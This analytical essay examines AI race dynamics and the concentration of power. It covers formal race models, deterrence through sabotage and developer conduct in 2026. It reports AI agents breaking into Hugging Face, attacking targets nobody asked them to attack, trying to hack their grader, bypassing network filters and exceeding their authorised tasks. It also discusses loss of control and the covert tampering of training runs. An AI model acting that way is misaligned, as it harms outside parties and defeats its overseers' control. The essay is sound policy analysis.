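An attacker who wants to cause a disaster has to succeed once. Suppose that 1,000 groups each have one chance in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (They wouldn't be fully independent, since one good defence could stop many groups at once.)

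A ruler has to keep defeating challengers to stay in power. Suppose one of these groups somehow takes a capital city and has a 95% chance each month of holding off the army, its rivals and foreign governments. Its chance of still being in charge after five years is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Both calculations use invented numbers, but they show why spreading the same technology to more people affects the two dangers differently. Every new group adds to the chance of a catastrophe, while a group that wants to rule gains little from a weapon that its enemies also have.

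Ruling also requires officials and soldiers, or enough AI systems and robots to replace them, and a small group would start with neither. The group would also have to reveal itself so that people knew whom to obey, whereas an attacker can stay hidden for years.

Blackmail might get a small group money or free its prisoners, but it would be a hopeless way to govern a country. A group that threatened to release a deadly virus unless the government obeyed would have to repeat the threat for every tax and appointment, while intelligence services around the world looked for it. The threat is also hard to believe from anyone who hopes to live in the country afterwards.

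### Could a small group get around these obstacles?

Small groups have seized states before, as the coups in Dahomey and Ghana show. But those groups took over working states with their police and tax offices, and their members were soldiers whose standing in the military got other soldiers to obey. AI could help outsiders hack or deceive an army, but it couldn't easily give them that standing.

Armed movements are a stronger counterexample. The Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014 from a much larger garrison and ruled it for three years. But it had thousands of fighters, and it still lost the city to foreign-backed Iraqi forces. A group that destroyed a weak government might win territory in the same way, at least for a time.

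A small group could also disrupt a country at a moment when that helps a larger faction. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. He spoke to the country on live television through a journalist's phone and called his supporters into the streets, and by morning the coup was failing. A few skilled hackers who cut the phone networks that night might have changed the result. But the officers would then have ruled Turkey, and once they controlled the army they would have had little reason to share power with the hackers. Interfering in an election could also help a larger faction, but the damage is easier to repair, since a country can investigate the interference and, as Bernardi and colleagues suggest for extreme cases, hold the vote again.

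The hardest case for the claim is a small group that steals a model capable of superhuman hacking or strategy. If that model could seize computing power for itself, the group might not stay small for long. But the group would have to outcompete the company it stole from, which would have the same model, more computers and its government's support. It might succeed if the company and government were slow to use their own AI for defence. The group would also have to trust that the stolen model wasn't misaligned.

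### What if the world is easy to destroy?

This doesn't show that malicious users are the smaller danger overall. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Governments couldn't have banned the materials, and some people would have used the bomb. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing individual crimes and at governing itself globally. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today.

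On this view, the attackers are dangerous even though they could never rule. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and defenders have to stop them all. Someone who accepts the hypothesis can agree that a leading project is the greater threat to the distribution of power and still spend most of their effort on stopping terrorists.

How far that person should go depends on whether AI will make mass destruction easy before it makes defence easy, and on whether survivors could recover. The trial with beginners is mild evidence that AI hadn't made mass destruction easy by mid-2025, but it is little guide to 2027. RAND's proposed defence tries to make attackers fail at several points, by controlling access to information and genetic material, detecting misuse early and responding quickly. A weapon made from household materials would leave few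 points at which to stop it. Humanity might recover even after losing a billion people, while a dictatorship with loyal AI might never end, so a person who cares mainly about the very long run could reasonably fear the dictatorship more.

### Attacks that give power to somebody else

A small group could also change who holds power without gaining any itself. An attack can frighten a legislature into giving the government emergency powers, which the government may keep after the danger has passed. On 27 February 1933, a fire destroyed much of the German parliament building. Most historians think that a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, started it alone. Hitler's government, which van der Lubbe opposed, suspended freedom of speech and assembly the next day, and less than four weeks later parliament gave the cabinet the power to make laws on its own.

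The attempted coup in Turkey had a similar effect. The government declared a state of emergency that lasted two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In both countries the leaders already wanted more power, and the emergency made it easier to take.

AI could make emergency powers more dangerous, because a government would no longer need many informers and clerks to watch an entire population. After an AI-assisted pandemic, it could also take control of the leading AI project in the name of public safety, and most voters would probably approve. The attack would then have helped concentrate power in the government, even though the attackers couldn't have seized that power themselves.

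This outcome is far from automatic, as Japan's response to Aum Shinrikyo shows. After the subway attack, the government tried to use a law against subversive organisations to dissolve the cult completely. An independent commission refused in January 1997 because it didn't think the weakened cult was still enough of a threat. Parliament later passed a narrower law that let the authorities monitor groups that had committed mass murder. But the attack killed 13 or 14 people, and a commission might find it much harder to refuse after a million deaths.

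## What do formal models say about racing?

An AI project may be less willing to take time to test its systems when a rival is close behind than when it has a long lead. Several researchers have tried to make this reasoning exact with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into their models, so the models can't predict how likely a disaster is. But they make it easier to see which assumptions imply that racing is dangerous, and whether the danger is an accident or a ruler nobody can remove.

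### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

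A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

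- It can give up and hope that the leader's AI is safe. Its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it the higher score. It then wins, and its expected payoff is just below *s* − Δ.

Giving up is at least as good for the follower as overtaking if (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the best two.

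If Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A more careful leader would be overtaken. For example, if it chose 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by giving up but almost 0.3 by overtaking, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 70%. If *e* is only 0.2, however, the leader can choose full safety, because the follower gets 0.8 by giving up and slightly less by overtaking.

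Racing leaves both teams worse off. With an enmity of 0.5, if both chose full safety, the leader would still win and would get 1 instead of 0.4, while the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then win by cutting its safety to just below 0.8, and would get almost 0.8. Unless something prevents this, the leader can't rely on the safe arrangement.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

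The model's results depend on how much the teams know. The table shows the chance of disaster when skill levels are drawn at random between 0 and 2, calculated with the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
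| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity never makes the race safer in this model. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer together and each team has a smaller chance of winning if it is careful.

Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. If skill levels range from 0 to *μ*, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, where *s* is its safety level, so the expected gain is about *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the chance of that is 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, that gives full safety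 with two teams and a safety level of 0.4 with five.

Both patterns have exceptions. When each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster, because weak teams take the most risks and the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and skill ranging from 0 to 4, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, letting teams know each other's skill can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and skill ranging from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if the teams know each other's skill and 78% if each knows only its own.

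### A safer leader is also a more powerful one

With an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80% when the gap between the two teams is 0.1, 60% when it is 0.2, and zero when it is 0.5. A large lead would therefore be better for everyone if accidents were the only danger, but the leading project is also the one most likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The model leaves out this second danger because it assigns payoffs only to the teams, not to the people a winner might rule. A team that wins safely and then makes itself dictator of the world gets 1, the highest possible payoff.

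Adding those people can reverse the ranking. Suppose a safe AI would be worth 1 to outsiders if nobody used it to dominate them. With a gap of 0.2, the leader is too weak to dominate anyone completely, and outsiders keep 90% of that value. Since the AI is safe only 40% of the time, their expected value is 0.36. With a gap of 0.5, the AI is certainly safe, but the leader is strong enough that outsiders keep only 30%, and their expected value is 0.3. They would be slightly better off with the more accident-prone race. These numbers are invented, but anyone who says that a large lead is good for the world is implicitly assuming values for the same quantities.

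Enmity is also fixed in the model, although much of it presumably comes from fear of what a rival would do if it won. If a larger lead lets the winner dominate everyone else, the follower has more to fear, and the added enmity could cancel the effect of the larger lead on safety. For example, if the gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

Limiting what the winner could do would have the opposite effect. If the leader could make an enforceable promise to share control, and this reduced the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader could cut the chance of disaster from 60% to zero without losing the race. Protecting against concentrated power might therefore also reduce accidents. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams, but merging also removes a competitor that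 could have checked the winner.

### What if luck decides who wins?

In the original model, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a race between two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

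More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology extends a known approach, and less decisive when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If AI progress came predictably from larger training runs, developers would have a strong reason to skimp on safety. They would have less reason to do so if progress depended on rare insights, since a careful developer could still get lucky.

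Luck also changes the result about information. When states learn each other's abilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut more corners. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races. In the paper's main simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time, and safer when *m* is lower. Whether it is safer for AI companies to hide their progress therefore depends on the value of *m*, which nobody has measured.

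The paper illustrates these effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented much of that build-up. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 made Soviet progress public and showed that the two countries were close. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to the delayed American satellite programme.

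These cases show that fear of a rival speeds up programmes, but they are weaker evidence that it makes the technology itself less safe, which is what the model is about. The best-known case of a rival making a technology less safe is the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, which went ahead although some physicists still worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly attribute such risk-taking to uncertainty about Germany's progress. That may explain the earlier haste, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

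Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company that comes second may still run a dangerous system. A final variation, from Emery-Xu and colleagues, makes overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions protect it less. When neither state knows its ability and enmity is 0.9, giving both states equal weight reduces the safety level they choose by 45%, or by less where the cap at full safety would otherwise have limited their choice. For frontier projects that are only weeks apart, equal weights may be more realistic than counting only the winner.

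### Can a close race be safer?

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once. In practice, a state can wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) therefore models a race between two states over many periods. In each period, the states may learn more about the technology. Each then deploys the most powerful version it can build, deploys a weaker version that it understands better, or waits.

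In this model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A follower that is hopelessly behind gives up, but one that is only somewhat behind may gamble on a risky deployment if it hates the leader and its cruder technology has a decent chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one example, each deployment by the follower carries an 11% risk of disaster, compared with 1% if it catches up and deploys the weaker version.

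The leader may respond by taking more risks too, partly to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. A modest lead can therefore be more dangerous than either a very small or a very large one, because it makes the follower desperate without making it give up. Whether a lead in AI has this effect depends on how much a follower could achieve with a model several months old.

Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety research can backfire. In one example, two states have fairly low enmity and one is slightly ahead. If deploying the most powerful version of the technology each can build carries a 21% risk of disaster, the follower waits, and so does the leader. If safety research reduces the risk to just under 17%, both states deploy at once, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further reductions would then make a disaster less likely, because both states are already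 deploying. So safety research is most useful when it reduces the risk by a lot or when the states would have deployed anyway.

The model's definition of a disaster includes terrorists obtaining a weapon of mass destruction. Racing could therefore also make malicious use more likely, for example if a hurried project neglected the security of its AI models. In the model, that outcome is a loss for both states. Like the other formal models, this one includes no separate penalty for a victory that lets one state rule the other's citizens.

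In all three models, enmity tends to make races more dangerous. Their results differ on whether a larger lead makes the race safer and whether rivals should reveal their abilities. The models therefore support only part of the premise that racing makes the leading project more dangerous. Racing gives the project a reason to be careless. But whether it also makes the project more likely to end up in charge depends on how the lead grows, which none of the models explains.

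### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Some people argue that the United States has to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at almost all mental work, before China does. This argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that, if both are true, racing exposes the United States to three dangers.

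The first is war. A project that could make Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons useless would threaten those countries' survival, so they might attack it before it succeeded. They would leave it alone only if they didn't understand superintelligence, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. But if they didn't understand superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race them. The project would also be hard to keep secret, because it would need huge data centres. And a rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no time for caution. Good security wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals would have more reason to attack if they couldn't erase the American lead by stealing the model.

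If the project survives, the system might escape its developers' control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true. The project's advantage is probably decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, because otherwise other countries would have time to catch up. That speed would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Losing control would also be especially dangerous if the system could defeat every army.

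Even if an AI system is controlled, the few people in charge of it could use it for a coup and destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Racing increases this risk because a project in a hurry would work in secret, with little public oversight. An American victory over China could therefore still leave most Americans with no say.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so the state should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. If that is right, inspections would only need to be moderately reliable.

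The conclusion depends heavily on what a state expects to gain by racing alone:

| Value of racing alone | Trust needed before holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| 12 | Holding back is never better |

In the last row, the states face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The two teams in *Racing to the Precipice* face a similar problem, since the follower gains by cutting corners even if the leader is fully safe. But those teams can't agree to leave the AI unbuilt, and Katzke and Futerman think states can.

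An American president might well believe that the United States could control superintelligence and avoid a war, and so put the value of racing alone at close to 10 or higher. The three dangers make that belief less reasonable, but they don't rule it out. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese lead as bad as losing control, it will build. It would prefer to hold back only if it thought China was less than 10% likely to build.

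The third danger is that a few officials seize power. This would harm the state as a whole, but the people making the decision may benefit. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the state as a single rational actor, which simplifies the argument but leaves out the officials most likely to ignore it.

Verification is another weak point. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a voluntary halt is implausible because militaries want the very abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply that superintelligence would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and that inspectors, whistleblowers and monitoring built into chips could help. They admit that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less compute.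 An intelligence explosion driven by software is especially problematic for their argument because the data centres might look the same before and after.

People also differ in what they are willing to risk. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, thought no one should accept more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that losing to a rival is worse than risking nuclear war. A government that took the slogan literally would have an enmity above 1, which all three race models exclude. Such a government might keep racing even if it accepted everything Katzke and Futerman say about the dangers.

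### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a bid for dominance to provoke attacks, but they want the threat of attack to deter it. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower knew that launching a nuclear attack would bring its own destruction. If a state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none should try. They think this already roughly describes relations between the major AI powers.

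Rivals could begin by spying on the project. They could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with its training data, or have hackers make a training run quietly fail. The model for such attacks is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If sabotage failed, rivals could openly attack the power supply or cooling of data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres themselves. Protecting a project from all these attacks would be very difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting the largest data centres deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, without stopping insiders or hackers.

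They propose several measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would make clear in advance which projects they would attack and how an attack might escalate. Developers would build large data centres far from cities. States would let inspectors confirm that ordinary AI services aren't secret attempts to build superintelligence. AI systems might eventually do these inspections and report only whether a project had broken the rules, so that its other information stayed secret.

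If deterrence worked, it would weaken the premise that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A six-month lead would be little use if trying to dominate led a rival to wreck the project. Deterrence could also make an agreement to hold back easier to reach, because a project would gain less by racing while others held back.

But rivals would have to notice the danger in time. AI progress is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack because it is gradual and much of it happens inside computers that also serve ordinary customers. If rivals waited for clear proof, an intelligence explosion might be nearly over before they acted, but if they acted on weak evidence, they might attack a harmless project. The leading project would probably also have the best AI for finding spies and repairing software, so sabotage could become harder when it was most urgent.

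Sabotage could also start the war it was supposed to prevent. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might gamble on a limited strike, hoping that the United States would be unwilling to escalate. They cite a war game in which countries that fell behind in AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though a war game is weak evidence about real governments. Suppose a rival sees a 20% chance that a project will leave it dominated, thinks sabotage would work half the time, and considers domination as bad as war. Sabotage would then cut the chance of domination by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of war by less than that. If the chance of domination were 80%, the limit would be 40 points.

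Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks because they are less likely to escalate and leave fewer traces. But an attack that nobody can trace does little to warn others. Covert tampering could also make a model unpredictable without making it weak, and its developers might deploy it without knowing about the tampering.

Deterrence would do least to protect people from their own governments. China might risk a conflict to stop the United States from dominating it, but it would have little reason to risk one to stop an American president from using AI to win elections or silence critics. Small countries couldn't credibly threaten a superpower's data centres. Even a stable standoff could therefore leave several countries under governments that had powerful AI and that their people had no way to remove.

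## How has competition changed what developers and states do?

If racing makes the leading project more dangerous, a close race should lead developers to spend less on safety, give their rivals as the reason, keep more of their work secret, and merge or turn to a government for help. The race in 2026 was close enough to check these predictions, since OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level on Epoch AI's index in June. Developers also had a motive to race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

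### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. It used to commit Anthropic to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

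That condition closely matches the prediction that developers will cite their rivals. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic does less safety work, because the situation the old promise covered may never have arisen, and the new policy also relies on published risk reports.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz repeats a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, of Anthropic's choices that favour speed. It includes the new policy, computing deals worth $500 billion, and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost the company money or slowed it down, such as strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were substantial but thinks circumstances forced several of these choices.

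In its October filing, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warns investors that it could lose ground as well as profits, because safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is little evidence of how often Anthropic chooses speed. But it confirms that the company sees the trade-off between safety and speed on which the race models are based.

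### Slowing down with a rival close behind

Events in the second half of 2026 fit the predictions less well. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the system grading it. Over the following months, both leading companies held back some of their work.

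| Month | Company | What it held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models, for about two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Agents had got around limits on their internet access or probed government websites |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
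| November | Anthropic | The start of training its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports the August pause. Accounts of the September pause differ about the cause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an agent that bypassed a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, covers the cancelled release.

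These pauses are evidence against the simplest form of the prediction, in which a developer never gives up time while a rival is close. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, only days before OpenAI's second pause became public. But a company whose agents have just attacked outsiders also has to consider lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, so pausing may have served OpenAI's commercial interests too. If it did, the pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted.

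Anthropic's delay is a better test because, by its own account, nothing had gone wrong. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The first prediction implies the opposite. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, reports that the delay gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

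Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company also kept selling new products, releasing two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the October filing already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

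An earlier delay may have been a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic used its lead to be careful in the same year that it withdrew its promise to do so.

### How much caution can one company afford?

In November Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

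Competition could explain the difference. Suppose a company stopped all progress during the wait, while a rival's capability kept doubling every four months. The rival would gain about 8% in 14 days, and between 40% and 70% in 60 to 90 days. The company would actually lose less ground than this, because the rule blocks only one use of one model. But if an intelligence explosion made capability double every half month, the rival's relative capability would almost double during a complete stop of 14 days, and grow by a factor of 15 to 60 during one of 60 to 90 days. A voluntary wait is therefore most useful during a fast feedback loop, but that is also when a company would lose the most ground by waiting and be most tempted to abandon the wait.

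Business Standard treats the shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei calls it an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Both explanations could be true.

### Asking everyone to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of that automation. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The letter is evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure and that many of them want a way out of it. A model that assumes developers have a fixed desire to beat rivals leaves out this wish to escape the pressure.

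Amodei took up the idea on 12 September. He used to think a slowdown made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that researchers could use an extra year or two to make it safer. His plan has three steps:

- Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's.
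- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that inviting people to watch is not the same as slowing down, and that every measure that would slow the company depended on someone else. The criticism was fair in September, but the November delay partly addresses it.

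Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". In Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says the essay points towards the right path, though the details need work. Amodei and Altman disagreed about antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit output. Amodei wanted the government to grant an exemption, while Altman said companies could begin without one.

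Public agreement commits a company to little, and some of these rivals had other reasons to be friendly. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that companies in the race shouldn't police themselves. Anthropic's own delays are better evidence of sincerity than its proposals for joint limits, because a leader that slows down alone risks losing its place, while a limit that slowed everyone equally would preserve it.

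Amodei accepts part of the criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile, because rivals copy the speed along with the safeguards. He also thinks Anthropic's safeguards are far too weak.

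### How did governments respond?

Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Each side cited its rival as a reason to distrust a slowdown, much as developers would under the second prediction.

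Both governments soon made smaller concessions. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The reporting channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. At the end of November Amodei welcomed it but still wanted the United States to keep its export controls.

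On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes an agreement that relies on the companies to police themselves, and no court can enforce it. Calvin lists Anthropic's comment after the accord as "you can't do safety from second place". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later statement that a company that isn't leading can still pull others towards safety, though less powerfully.

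By December the accord's main idea had produced some results. METR had agreed in October to assess Anthropic, and in November it reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei then asked for binding law. His November proposal would require companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally, or release it. Authorities could block training or deployment that posed unacceptable risks. This partly confirms the prediction that competing developers turn to the state. But the theory more often predicts that a developer will seek the state's protection or partnership, while Anthropic is asking the state to restrain both Anthropic and its rivals.

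There are also signs of that closer relationship. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, to work on offensive hacking. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Anthropic publicly disputed the order, so it was in conflict with the government while reportedly also working with it. None of these episodes involved a merger between frontier projects.

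### What happened when people played the race as a game?

Because the real race is happening only once, some researchers have run simulations in which people play the competitors. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort before seeing what the others had done. Teams could keep their choices secret. A facilitator decided the results, and a dice roll usually determined whether the final AI system was safe.

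Five games took place at effective altruism conferences. The other 38 were for existing groups, such as university courses, think tanks and insurance companies, and four of those 38 were for AI companies. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players were working in AI development or governance, or training to.

The players behaved much as the four predictions say. Company teams told governments that safety was important, but devoted little of their own research to it until near the end. Some signed agreements to slow down but secretly carried on. Theft of models or research was among the most common events. American companies generally sided with their government and Chinese companies with theirs, and late in the game governments often tried to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

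No team delayed its final deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. In some games, players had paused much earlier, before anyone had AI that advanced, and those games often ended better. The real pauses of 2026 resemble these early ones because they involved models that still need human help to build their successors. They are therefore poor evidence of what a company would do once it could make that final deployment.

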